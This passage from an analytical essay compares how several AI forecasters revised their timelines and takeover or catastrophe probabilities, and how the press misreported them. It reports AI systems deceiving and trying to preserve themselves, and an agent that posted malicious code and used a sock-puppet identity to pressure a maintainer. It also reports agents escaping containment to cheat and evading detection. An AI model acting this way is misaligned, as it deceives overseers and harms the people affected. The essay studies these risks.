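The 15% estimate covers only the period to September 2029, so it is a minimum for the chance that a takeover ever happens. The drop from 22% therefore doesn't mean that the risk has fallen, but it doesn't prove that the total has risen either. Christiano could have kept his total at 22% throughout and learned only that more than two thirds of the risk falls in the next three years.

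The two conditional estimates are the most comparable, and both are about 50%. But that risk is much more frightening by late 2029 than at some unknown date. Even this change could be entirely about timing, since Christiano had allowed for a risk of 80–90% if people never made an effort.

His timeline has certainly become shorter. In his earlier interview with Patel, in October 2023, he put the chance of AI able to build a Dyson sphere (a structure that captures all the energy of a star) at 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. Superintelligence as he described it in November might fall short of that, and the new estimate assumes no slowdown, so the exact size of the change is unclear. But a one-in-three chance within a year is much higher than 15% within about seven years. Mowshowitz likewise thought that Christiano could have described much the same world in 2016, except for the timing.

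### What changed his mind

Christiano has been open about changing his mind. "I now believe there is a meaningful risk" of losing control very soon, he wrote in September, and he told Patel that a hypothetical risk had become a severe one over the next six to twelve months. But no passage has been found in which he compares the new probabilities with those of 2023. By the labels used earlier, he acknowledged the change of view and gave reasons, though the change from the specific 2023 figures remains unacknowledged. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) gave readers some of the contrast by describing him as a longstanding believer that AI would take off fairly gradually and be made safe.

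The first reason Christiano gave in September was automated research. OpenAI had predicted that it might be able to fully automate AI research within eighteen months, and Christiano's own estimate was several months to several years. After that, he thought, better AI could do more and better AI research, and six months might bring more progress in algorithms than the field had made in the nearly ten years since the invention of the Transformer, the design behind current language models. He stressed that the evidence for this feedback loop was very uncertain.

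By November he had more evidence. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, he pointed to two signs of how fast AI was progressing: hundreds of mathematics results that AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had produced in about a month, and METR's report on faster progress at Anthropic. METR began as a team inside ARC, so Christiano was relying partly on a group that was once part of his own organization.

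In 2023, Christiano had said it was unclear how hard it would be to avoid an AI takeover, partly because nobody knew whether AI systems would learn to deceive the people training them. His September statement argued that training AI agents to maximize reward may teach them to seek power and cover their tracks, and that recent incidents had made this more than a theory. In Toronto he described one incident, in which a Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that when a human maintainer got in the way, the agent created a second identity, posing as an ordinary user, to argue that its request was reasonable.

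This is a reason both to raise the probability of a takeover once powerful AI exists and to bring the date forward. Christiano did not say how much of the change came from each. He also did not update the 2023 list, so readers cannot tell whether the 22% moved as much as the timeline.

### How the press handled the conditions

Christiano's most quoted remark from Toronto, which included no number, was that for most people in the room, the most likely reason they would die was an AI accident. Gibbs (2026) used the remark in the headline of a Newsweek article, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, and gave neither the odds nor the condition. Wells went further in a subtitle, which attributed to Christiano the claim that AI will "probably kill most of us".

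An AI accident can be the most likely cause of death without being more likely than all other causes combined. Heart disease, the leading cause in the United States, accounts for roughly a fifth of deaths, so an AI accident would need only a slightly larger share to overtake it. In 2023, Christiano put the chance that most humans would die at 20%, which was already close to that level. He could almost have made his Toronto statement then, even though it sounds like a dramatic reversal.

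Field's Forbes Australia headline used the three-year warning, again without a probability. Dellinger's (2026) Gizmodo article, *OpenAI Board Member Tells Audience an AI Accident Is the Most Likely*, did better. It kept the three years and the condition attached to the coin flip, and it also reported the September figures, which gave readers a comparison. But Dellinger also joked about the risk of "total annihilation", although the coin flip was for a takeover, which people might survive.

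The worst error came when a journalist combined the deadlines. Wilkins (2026) opened the Futurism article *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved” in One Year* by giving a 50% chance of a takeover "over the next year or so". Christiano had put the one-year risk near 10%, and his 50% figure covered three years at top speed, so Wilkins made the near-term risk about five times too high. The top-speed condition appeared only in a quotation further down. The article also credited Christiano with the sentence in its headline, which came from Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research.

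Constantin's headline used only the interview's unconditional figure, rounding "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" to "about 10%". The rounding lost little except Christiano's vagueness. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026) included the condition in the headline and explained that the one-year and three-year estimates were separate. Journalists could therefore report the figures correctly in little space.

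Christiano's estimates would have been harder to misquote in a single written table. He gave most of the numbers in speech, over two appearances a week apart, and the condition attached to them changed between the two. Patel's title, which warns that AI able to overthrow the government could be 12 months away, is accurate, but a hurried reader can easily misread "able to" as "will".

### A warning from OpenAI's board

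Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, in September 2026. He sits on its Safety and Security Committee and is a non-voting observer on the company's board. He is also a senior technical adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he recuses himself from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. He told Patel that he was speaking as a private citizen, not for the board. Field's article identified him only as "formerly of OpenAI" and did not mention the board seat.

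Christiano's board seat may be a reason to take his warning more seriously. A director has little to gain from telling the public that his company's industry may lose control of its products, and Christiano said in September that OpenAI was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Some commenters thought his new position had made him soften the tone of the September statement. If so, his real view was bleaker than the text suggested. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, gave Christiano's words considerable weight because of his standing as a researcher and former government official, and took the interview as a further reason to expect transformative AI sooner. Readers who have already revised their views in response to METR's report risk double counting, because Christiano's estimate is based partly on the same evidence.

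Critics draw the opposite conclusion. Wilkins argued that if Christiano believed what he says, he would not help run an AI company. Dellinger noted that some of the researchers raising the alarm work for nonprofits that need donations, and that urgency helps raise money. A commenter who, like Christiano, had once been affiliated with OpenAI feared that this connection would keep Christiano from speaking honestly about AI companies. Another asked about the non-disparagement agreement that OpenAI used to require departing staff to sign. Christiano confirmed that he had signed the standard agreement, which he had never mentioned in public, and said that he held no OpenAI shares.

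These objections matter more for his judgement of OpenAI than for his probabilities. An interest in fundraising would raise his estimates and loyalty to the company would lower them, but outsiders can't measure either. What he may have learned in private is a more awkward problem, because his warnings became more urgent within two months of his joining the board. Although he cited public evidence and spoke as a private citizen, readers can't tell whether confidential information influenced the November figures.

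An agreement with California's attorney general lets the committee require safety measures and halt a release. One commenter objected that most of the danger comes earlier, when a company trains a model and uses it internally. Christiano's scenario, in which AI speeds up AI research inside the companies, fits that objection.

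## Redwood Research and Mechanize: how near and distant forecasters revised on the same evidence

Ryan Greenblatt and Ege Erdil have followed the same public benchmarks as Christiano and the AI Futures Project, but their own medians are years apart. Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, a small nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under human control. In August 2025 he lowered his probability that AI would automate AI research before 2029, and by April 2026 he had raised it to roughly its earlier level. Erdil co-founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work. His median is still more than a decade away, but he now sees a real chance of a sudden acceleration that he used to consider implausible.

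### Greenblatt's revision after GPT-5

At the start of 2025, Greenblatt gave a 25% chance that AI would be able to do all AI research and development by the start of 2029, and a 50% chance by the start of 2033. He saw reasonable arguments that progress would be very fast that year because companies were scaling up reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success. By those arguments, AI might have been completing eight-hour tasks half the time by August, but it wasn't. After OpenAI released GPT-5 that month, he lowered the two figures to 15% and 45% in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025).

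He worked from the doubling time of METR's time horizon, which had been about 210 days over the long run, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days so far in 2025. The release of a single model, OpenAI's o3, could account for the faster pace in 2025, so he assumed 170 days for the next two years or so. At that pace, AI was four years away from completing month-long tasks 80% of the time. Four years contain

4 × 365 / 170 ≈ 8.6 doublings,

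which lengthen the time horizon nearly 400-fold. To get there by the start of 2028, AI would have to double its time horizon every 96 days on average. Greenblatt put the chance of that at about 25%.

AI that could pass month-long benchmark tasks would still not be ready to take over a company's research. He estimated that it would need about two more years to automate all research engineering, then three to 18 months to automate the rest of AI research. Those gaps would probably be shorter if AI had reached the month-long tasks early, but they still left little time before 2029. His figure for 2033 fell by less because fairly fast progress in 2025 had made him more confident that the trend would last, which partly offset his disappointment that there had been no leap.

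One commenter asked whether he was reading too much into a single release, since OpenAI might have designed GPT-5 to be cheap to run rather than as capable as possible. That is a good reason to give GPT-5 less weight as evidence, but he based his doubling times on many models.

Greenblatt also explained where he differed from Kokotajlo, whose median moved to the end of 2029 that month after the two talked. Kokotajlo gave about a 35% chance that, before AI reached month-long tasks, doublings would become twice as fast as Greenblatt expected. Greenblatt put the chance at 10–15%. He also expected the step from those tasks to automated engineering to take longer than Kokotajlo did.

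### A test for Anthropic's early-2027 date

In March 2025, Anthropic wrote that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, meaning AI at least as capable as Nobel Prize winners in most fields. That November, in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt put the chance of this at about 6%. Anthropic's statements ranged from "we expect" to "could emerge as soon as", so he assumed the company meant a probability of about 50%. He would count the prediction as wrong if AI obviously couldn't automate AI research, other remote scientific work or most remote office jobs by the start of July 2027.

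To avoid waiting that long, he worked out what 2026 would have to look like if Anthropic were right. He took the *AI 2027* scenario, compressed it to 60% of its length and counted backwards from March 2027. On this schedule, AI would make research engineers almost three times as fast by June 2026 and five times as fast by September, and would fully automate their work in December. Greenblatt himself expected that at the end of 2026 AI would make engineers about 1.75 times as fast and would typically manage tasks that take a person nearly a day.

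Greenblatt then wrote down how each outcome would change his forecast. If 2026 went as he expected, he would move his dates slightly later and lower his probability of full research automation before 2029. If the Anthropic schedule held through June, he would put a 20% probability on full automation before May 2027 and move his median to around mid-2029. Christiano had made a similar commitment about the mathematics olympiad. Greenblatt's commitment covers more cases, but some of its conditions are hard for outsiders to check, especially how much a company's own engineers have sped up.

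Greenblatt's main argument was that trends pointed to slower progress. If METR's long-run trend continued, AI would have a 50% success rate on 16-hour tasks at the end of 2026, far short of automating engineering. A commenter objected that recent doublings in task length had taken closer to three and a half months than seven. Five months later, Greenblatt put the doubling time for 2025 at roughly three and a half months.

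### The reversal in spring 2026

The title of Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) names the development that impressed Greenblatt most ("SWE" is software engineering). He had nearly doubled his probability of full research automation by the end of 2028:

| When | Full automation of AI research before 2029 | Longer-term figure |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | about 25% | about 50% by the start of 2033 |
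| August 2025 | about 15% | about 45% by the start of 2033 |
| April 2026 | about 26% | 50% by early 2031, for an easier milestone |

The last row needs care because Greenblatt had started using a slightly weaker milestone, which he called parity. AI reaches parity in AI research when a company would be better off firing all its human researchers than going back to the AI of 2020. Firing them at that point might still slow the company down noticeably, whereas under full automation it would lose only about 5% of its speed. Greenblatt disclosed the switch and gave 30% for parity by the end of 2028 and "perhaps 26%" for full automation, so comparing the 30% with August's 15% would overstate the change by about a third. He wrote that his forecasts "(mostly? probably?)" left out aggressive government action to slow AI down.

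Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 were significantly better than Greenblatt had expected, and Opus 4.6 then exceeded his expectations again. He had also seen AI agents complete software projects that would take people months or years, when the agents could easily check their own work and the projects needed no new ideas. An agent can write tests for such a project, run them and keep fixing whatever fails, so an occasional bad decision does little harm. Greenblatt had expected the time horizon on these tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's. He now put the ratio at around 20, thought it could easily be above 100, and called the old figure an error.

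His own experiments also suggested a limit. He set agents to work on two large software projects, each of which would take 3 to 30 person-years, and they did what looked like three to twelve months of useful work. On a hard AI research task, the agents made only a few days' progress, or slightly more than a week's. They were poor at finding ideas and deciding which to pursue, and spent most of their time on small adjustments. He thought this kind of judgement was improving much more slowly than general ability, and that most AI research depends on it or on expensive experiments.

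A reader noticed that the measured trend could not explain the size of the revision. At a doubling time of 125 days, AI would reach month-long tasks only about six months earlier than Greenblatt had forecast in August, yet his median for full automation had moved about two years. Greenblatt answered that he now expected faster progress, more acceleration from AI itself and an earlier start to superexponential growth. Much of the revision therefore came from his view of how AI progress speeds up further progress.

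He was also still changing his mind as he wrote. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's April forecasts, he first placed himself between Kokotajlo and Lifland, with a 25% chance of full research automation by about mid-2028. After rechecking his numbers, he withdrew that description and said he was close to Lifland on both milestones, somewhat earlier on the Automated Coder and later on TED-AI. He explained that the correction came mostly from thinking harder about what he ought to believe, and added that his views were evidently not very stable on reflection. In the post, he gave 26% for the end of 2028, barely more than he had just given for the middle of that year.

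So about half a year of movement came from reflection, without a new model or benchmark. The AI Futures Project's whole revision in August 2026 was no larger. Greenblatt still defended giving exact percentages, because he thought rounding them to the nearest 5% or 10% would make his forecasts slightly worse. Even if he is right, a shift of a few points in his estimates is too small to treat as news.

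He also warned about subtracting one median date from another. His medians for parity in AI research and for TED-AI are about three and a half years apart, but he expects only about 1.75 years between the two events if parity arrives before 2035. The medians are further apart because each step has some chance of taking very long, and these long delays add up, which pushes back the median for the later event. Readers who subtract the dates will therefore think he expects about twice as much time to prepare as he does.

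A search turns up no newer figure from Greenblatt, but he has stated another condition for revising his timelines. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists a piece by him whose title says he would "radically shorten" them if Mythos had really made Anthropic's employees four times as productive. Evidence since then is mixed. In 2025 he had estimated that making engineers ten times as fast would speed up AI progress by only about 70%, and the AI Futures Project inferred a speed-up of that size from METR's November report. By those numbers, 2026 has followed his schedule for Anthropic much more closely than his own forecast. The OpenAI staff survey, however, suggests a far smaller effect.

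### Shlegeris's "maybe 20%" and who said it

Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, gave a more alarming estimate in a post on X responding to the forecast that Lifland and colleagues published on 10 November 2026. By 11 November, Wennerberg (2026) had quoted him in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* Shlegeris saw a "maybe 20%" chance that misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, would stop the reader from "going about life normally" within twelve months. The reader might be dead, enslaved, or suffering from collateral damage such as a major war or the release of bioweapons.

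This event is broader than an AI takeover because it would include a failed takeover that started a war. Shlegeris could therefore give it a 20% chance and still agree with Christiano, who put the one-year risk of takeover nearer 10% than 1%. Without an earlier estimate from Shlegeris for the same event, we can't tell whether the 20% is a revision.

Shlegeris's estimate is also hard to reconcile with the April forecast of his colleague Greenblatt, who gave full research automation only a 26% chance by the end of 2028, and less by November 2027, when the year covered by Shlegeris's estimate ends. If the disaster requires AI that has already taken over AI research, Shlegeris must either expect that takeover much sooner than Greenblatt did in April or think it would almost always end badly. But a less capable AI might also cause the disaster. The two estimates were made seven months apart, during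 rapid progress, so the gap may not reflect a current disagreement within Redwood.

In Futurism's article of 16 November, Wilkins then wrongly credited the sentence to Christiano. Wilkins placed it between two of Christiano's remarks about the coin flip, joined them with "Christiano continued", and cited Gizmodo as the source. In the Gizmodo article, Dellinger attributes the sentence to Shlegeris in a separate paragraph from Christiano's remarks and links to Shlegeris's post. Wilkins also cut the bracketed examples at the end of the sentence. A day later, 24 Канал repeated the mistake for Ukrainian readers in *Член ради директорів OpenAI каже, що вже за рік ми можемо опинитися* (2026).

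Shlegeris wrote the sentence. Wennerberg had quoted it and credited him five days before Futurism's article, and Wilkins's own source also credits him. Christiano is very unlikely to have repeated it in Toronto. Gibbs, who reported on the opening lecture the next day, quotes nothing like it. Only the recordings of Christiano's three lectures could rule it out entirely, but Futurism's article is no evidence that he repeated it.

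The mistake made "dead or enslaved" sound like an insider's admission about OpenAI, because it attributed the estimate to a director of the company's controlling nonprofit. Shlegeris runs an outside research group and was commenting on another group's forecast. Readers who saw both articles might also have concluded that Christiano had doubled his one-year estimate within days.

### Erdil's median and his 20%

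Erdil worked on AI forecasts at the research group Epoch AI before he helped found Mechanize. In April 2025 he and his co-founder Tamay Besiroglu appeared on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, where Patel introduced them as having timelines of 2045 or later. The episode's title put AGI thirty years away, or around 2055. They argued that AI still lacked several important abilities, and that the growth in computing power behind earlier advances could not continue at the same rate for long. They did not find an intelligence explosion plausible, though they expected AI to eventually make the economy grow explosively.

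When Erdil returned in November 2026, he was working at Google DeepMind. Patel (2026) brought him together with Kokotajlo in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, expecting a debate, but found that they agreed on far more than he had thought. Patel reports that Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, and that Erdil sees about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts that chance above 50%.

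Erdil's median has moved by about five years in nineteen months, if "2045 or later" and "full automation" refer to the same thing. His near-term forecast has changed more. He now gives something he had thought implausible a probability comparable to the 15% that Greenblatt gave in August 2025 to automated AI research before 2029. Neither Patel in his summary nor Erdil in his opening answer connects the new figures with the old ones.

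Patel's 20% is also a little higher than Erdil's estimate in the conversation, "maybe" 10–20% over the next three years. It matches the top of Erdil's range, but Patel's deadline is the end of 2028, eleven months before Erdil's three years end in November 2029. If the chance is the same every month, 10–20% over 36 months is about 7–14% over the 25 months to the end of 2028.

Erdil's median of 2040 is compatible with serious concern about the next two years. If AI that outperforms every expert would soon lead to full automation, then on Patel's figures Erdil puts 20 percentage points on the period before 2029 and the next 30 on the eleven years to 2040. That is about ten points a year at first and fewer than three a year afterwards. He expects either the explosion to happen soon or the change to take a long time, which can't be seen from a single median date.

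Patel also overstated Kokotajlo's view, opening with the claim that Kokotajlo believed AI was likely to kill everyone within a few years. Kokotajlo corrected him, saying that people would probably lose control to misaligned AI in a couple of years unless they slowed the AI companies down substantially, but that he did not think everyone would probably be dead by then. He called full automation of AI research "slightly more likely than not in 2027" and said it might come in 2028 or 2029. This clarifies what the AI Futures Project meant by "likely" on 10 November. In his written introduction, Patel makes the stronger claim that Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027.

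Both men thought that their probabilities were not hugely different, and that either was high enough to justify a serious plan for a world transformed by AI. They also agreed that the United States should stop antagonizing China if it may need a global treaty on superintelligence. But Erdil thought it was too early to pause AI development, and they disagreed about how well far more powerful AI systems would treat people.

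Erdil also made checkable predictions for 2027. He expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, and AI that can control robots well enough to do simple jobs such as folding laundry at about human speed. If both predictions come true, they will show that Erdil can anticipate fast progress, but they won't settle his disagreement with Kokotajlo, because someone who expects automated AI research in 2027 could predict the same things.

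### Why the same result moves one forecaster and not another

Erdil told Patel that he differed from both Kokotajlo and Christiano mainly over the "software-only singularity". In this scenario, AI gets much better at using a roughly fixed supply of chips and real-world data for AI research. The improved AI makes further improvements, and the loop continues for many orders of magnitude before it fizzles out. It might fit ten years of progress into six months. Erdil does not think the evidence justifies high confidence in this scenario.

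A better benchmark score is mostly evidence of how soon AI will be able to do research. Greenblatt thinks rapid acceleration after that point is likely but not guaranteed, so an earlier date for automated research brings most of his later dates forward too. Someone who expects limits on chips and data to slow AI after that point can accept the same score and hardly change the date for full automation.

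In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026), a researcher who models AI takeoff, separates these two questions. After METR's report, he moved strongly towards expecting earlier automation of AI research, but only moderately towards expecting an intelligence explosion. He breaks the feedback loop into steps, in which more capable AI supplies more research labour, the labour increases total research effort, and the effort produces more capable AI.

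METR's findings changed his view of the labour step most, because recent gains in capability had added much more labour than he expected. A shortage of computing power would appear in the step from labour to total effort. Progress had already roughly doubled in speed without such a shortage, which rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks that he had seen economists make. It doesn't rule out a later shortage, which he had always thought more plausible. Some algorithms may also work only at a scale AI companies haven't reached, in which case the companies would still need more chips before they could use better ideas. Erdil can therefore accept METR's whole report and still reasonably keep most of his doubts.

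Forecasters can also disagree about the trend itself. *METR Time Horizons* considers whether the rapid growth of 2024 and 2025 was an aberration. If companies achieved it by scaling up reinforcement learning, it may last only as long as they can keep scaling, "probably not much more than another year". A forecaster who believes this will treat several quick doublings as a temporary gain. Greenblatt similarly suspected that o3 had caused a one-time jump in 2025, but he gave that explanation less weight after further surprises.

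Forecasters also disagree about which tasks a benchmark represents. In late 2025, Greenblatt guessed that AI's time horizon on engineering work inside AI companies was about half as long as on METR's tasks. By spring, he thought it was about 20 times as long on software projects that are easy to check. His experiments produced months of software work and perhaps a week of AI research. A sceptic could cite the second result as evidence that AI research is harder to automate than coding scores suggest, and Greenblatt accepts much of that argument. He still moved his dates earlier because very strong coding might speed up research substantially and had arrived sooner than he expected.

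Some of the difference is arithmetic. Suppose a strong feedback loop would make a result twice as likely as a weak one would. After seeing that result, a forecaster who gave a strong loop a 50% chance moves to 67%, while one who gave it 10% moves to 18%. Both gave the evidence the same weight, but the first moved 17 points and the second 8. So a distant forecaster who revises by less is not necessarily ignoring the evidence.

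### Interests on both sides

Redwood shares the fundraising interest that Dellinger pointed out, since its work seems more urgent if dangerous AI is close. Shlegeris's 20% fits that interest, but Greenblatt's record fits it less well, because he cut his near-term probability in August 2025 and then argued publicly that Anthropic's date was far too early.

Redwood's forecasters also belong to a small circle. Cotra, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Shlegeris all commented on Greenblatt's post about Anthropic or discussed it with him. Cotra thanked Greenblatt for help with the modelling in her analysis of METR's report. Such exchanges probably catch mistakes, but they make agreement within the group weaker evidence than agreement among strangers.

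Erdil's incentives have changed with his employer. Mechanize needed investors to believe that people could automate work and profit from it, which would have favoured an earlier date than 2045. His scepticism about an intelligence explosion suited the company better, because it made automation look like a gradual economic change that nobody needed to stop. Google DeepMind, where he now works, would have to halt much of its research in a pause, which he thinks would be premature. He was sceptical of an explosion before he joined, so the job can't have caused his doubts, but it could affect how readily he gives them up.

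## Yoshua Bengio and Dan Hendrycks: changed probabilities of catastrophe

Yoshua Bengio and Dan Hendrycks are better known for estimating how likely an AI catastrophe is than for predicting when it might happen. Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal, shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, the method behind current AI. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that is trying to design AI with no goals of its own. Hendrycks, a machine learning researcher, directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco. Both signed the center's one-sentence statement of May 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Bengio has explained his changes of mind at length but has given few numbers. Hendrycks gave his old and new probabilities together, but a search found no explanation from him for the change.

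### Bengio's shorter range

In his 2023 *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio wrote that before ChatGPT he had thought superhuman AI was 20 to 100 years away. Because of ChatGPT and GPT-4, he shortened this to 5 to 20 years, with a 95% confidence interval. He defined superhuman AI as AI that outperforms people on a vast array of tasks.

The two ranges touch only at 20 years, so the longest wait in the new one is the shortest in the old one. Taking the geometric mean of each range as a rough midpoint gives

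√(20 × 100) ≈ 45 years

√(5 × 20) = 10 years.

By that measure he moved his date about 35 years earlier. However, he gave the old range from memory and attached no confidence level to it. He still thought AI lacked fundamental pieces, including better reasoning. But language models had improved unexpectedly fast just by getting bigger, and he could no longer rule out that minor changes would close the gap within a few years.

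In an article first published in October 2025, Fortune reported that Bengio thought major risks could appear in five to ten years (2030 to 2035), or possibly sooner. His 2023 range for superhuman AI was 2028 to 2043. Major risks could appear before or after superhuman AI does, so the two statements don't show whether he had changed his mind.

### The 20% estimate

In 2023 Bengio also put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at around 20%. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, quotes the remark. He had spent weeks asking people to convince him not to worry, and nobody had succeeded.

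In an interview that July, he gave a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level ability within a decade, and a more than 50% chance that AI or people would turn the technology against humanity. Online lists of p(doom) figures have credited him with both 50% and 20%, perhaps because someone copied one of these two estimates instead of the overall probability he derived from them.

In the FAQ he proposed a similar calculation for readers to try, assuming no major change in regulation. It needs four probabilities:

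- *A*: within ten years, people know how to build superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford.
- *B*: given *A*, someone deliberately tells such an AI to do something catastrophic.
- *C*: given *A*, someone instructs it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- *D*: existing defences prevent a catastrophe even so.

The risk is then

*A* × [1 − (1 − *B*) × (1 − *C*)] × (1 − *D*).

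For example, with *A* at 50%, *B* and *C* at 40% each and *D* at 37.5%, it is

0.5 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.6) × 0.625 = 20%.

These values are only an illustration, but any result from this method, such as 20%, leaves out AI that arrives after ten years and assumes that governments do nothing new. The figure also covers more than extinction, because Bengio counted severe damage to human rights and democracy as catastrophic.

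A search found no later percentage from him and no passage in which he mentions the 20% again. But he came close to withdrawing it in an April 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, where he argued that nobody knows whether the probability is 0.1%, 1% or 90%, and that even 1% would be unacceptable.

### Why he had not worried earlier

Colleagues had been warning Bengio about AI for years before 2023, but he played down their arguments because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm. In an October 2026 essay for the publication Transformer, *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’*, he called this motivated reasoning, "believing what I needed to believe". He had told himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that other people would fix it in time. ChatGPT made it hard for him to keep believing that the risk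 was remote.

Bengio's estimate of the danger therefore rose for two reasons. The new models were evidence that superhuman AI was closer, and they also led him to take seriously some arguments he had already heard. Someone who had already accepted those arguments would have had less reason to raise their estimate after ChatGPT, so the size of Bengio's change partly reflects how wrong he thinks he was before.

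AI companies' behaviour also worried Bengio. He signed the March 2023 open letter asking for a six-month moratorium on advanced AI research, and in May, Fortune (2023) reported that he called the companies' competitive strategy "unhealthy". The companies did not pause. According to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, he decided that public warnings were not enough and began the work that became LawZero in spring 2024. In *Introducing LawZero*, published at its launch, he cited evidence that leading AI models were deceiving, cheating and trying to preserve themselves.

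### More hopeful in early 2026

In January 2026 Bengio said his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year. *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Bengio had felt "desperate" three years earlier because he had no idea how to solve the problem. He was now "very confident" that people could build AI without hidden goals.

Bengio's confidence rests on a design he calls Scientist AI. Companies first train a language model to predict what people would write, then reward it for answers people like. Bengio thinks both stages can give it goals that nobody chose, such as a drive for self-preservation copied from human writing. LawZero would use mostly the same text but label nearly all of it as things somebody said, and label a small part, such as mathematical proofs and the output of computer programs, as fact. The model would have to work out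 which underlying facts best explain what people said and attach a probability to each claim. If many people wrote that the Earth is flat, it could conclude that they were mistaken. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, compared this kind of predictor to a weather model, which has no preference about the weather. Scientist AI could first check the actions that other AI agents propose, and later serve as the basis for an agent.

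When 80,000 Hours asked Bengio what had made him more optimistic, he pointed to about eight months of mathematical work, in which he had turned his intuitions from the previous two years into precise training conditions under which an AI would have only a vanishingly small chance of doing harm of its own accord. In an undated clip on CEOInterviews' *Yoshua Bengio on AI safety*, he says he would have called such guarantees "impossible" two years earlier.

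Bengio does not claim that the guarantees cover people who misuse AI. In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, a talk from April 2025, he warned that anyone can delete the safety code from a model whose weights are public. In 2026 he said that a small group using AI to seize power was probably a likelier catastrophe than loss of control, because he now saw a way to avoid the second. The change in ranking thus doesn't mean that he thinks a dictatorship has become more likely. In the illustrative calculation, a perfect solution to misalignment that everybody adopted would set *C* to zero and leave

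0.5 × 0.4 × 0.625 = 12.5%,

which is more than half of the original risk.

Before a summit in India in February 2026, Bengio told Transformer that growing evidence of danger made him more optimistic that countries would work together (*Yoshua Bengio: ‘The ball is in policymakers’ hands’*).

### The call to leave the frontier companies

By autumn he sounded much more alarmed in public. In an interview carried in BNN Bloomberg's *‘We’re losing control,’ Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns* (2026), he called for guardrails like those on nuclear weapons. On 23 September he told the UN Security Council that AI agents had escaped containment to cheat on tasks, launched coordinated cyberattacks and tried to avoid detection (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*).

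In his essay of 8 October, he told researchers at the leading companies that it was time to leave if they truly put safety first. He argued that safety work inside the companies was not slowing the race enough and that governments were not on track to regulate in time. Yet he also wrote that he had "never been more confident" of a path to AI that stays under human control.

These positions are mostly compatible, because whether anybody can build controllable AI is a separate question from what the leading companies will build. In Bengio's 2023 formula, *C* is the chance that "someone on Earth" sets a dangerous AI loose. A safe design does little to reduce that chance while other developers keep using the old methods. His confidence in LawZero even strengthens the case for researchers to leave, because it suggests they could do more useful work elsewhere.

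Bengio's statements about timing are harder to reconcile. In January he thought his approach could be ready in "a reasonable number of years", possibly soon enough to matter. In October he wrote that LawZero and groups like it lacked time. He also went from hope to open doubt about politics in less than a year, and no passage has been found in which he compares the two views.

Fortune's January headline also overstated Bengio's claim by applying his optimism to "humanity's future", although the confidence he explained was about a technical problem. He gave no overall probability in either month, so his estimate could now be above or below 20%. He was still warning of danger on 24 November, in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.

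### Hendrycks: from about 20% to above 80%

*If Anyone Builds It* quotes Hendrycks as saying in 2023, "my p(doom) > 80%, but it has been lower in the past." He added that it had been about 20% two years earlier. Christiano has not been found to make a similar before-and-after comparison for his 2023 figures. Hendrycks did not include a reason, deadline or condition in the remark.

A probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, and 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so Hendrycks's odds of catastrophe rose at least sixteenfold. Christiano's rough allowance for day-to-day noise was a factor of two. To justify the whole rise, what Hendrycks learned in those two years would have to be sixteen times as likely in a world headed for catastrophe as in one that is not.

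One possible source is Hendrycks's own 2023 paper, *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. In it, he argued that competition among companies and armed forces will favour AI systems that are good at gaining influence, including by deception, over systems that are merely safe. *Can we make sense of AI Doom?*, a blog post from April 2023, quotes the economist Tyler Cowen as unable to understand why Hendrycks "sees so much force in his own paper". Nothing found so far connects the paper to the 80% estimate. ChatGPT and GPT-4 also came out in those two years, and the race between companies intensified.

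The meaning of Hendrycks's estimate depends on the missing reason. In a note on p(doom), *If Anyone Builds It* distinguishes people who think the world cannot prevent a catastrophe from people who think it could but won't. If Hendrycks had the race in mind, a treaty that ended it should sharply lower his estimate. If he thought the technical problem was unsolvable, a treaty would help only by stopping the technology.

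A search found no newer figure from Hendrycks, and in autumn 2026 online lists still showed "above 80%", dated December 2023. The lack of an update does not show that he still holds that estimate. *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (2025) groups him with Soares and describes campaigners like them as drifting towards fatalism, but this is a journalist's description of a mood and cannot be converted into a probability.

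### What triggered each change

The reasons that Bengio gives fall under different headings at different times, and Hendrycks's can only be guessed:

| Change | New AI capabilities | New arguments | Politics and company behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
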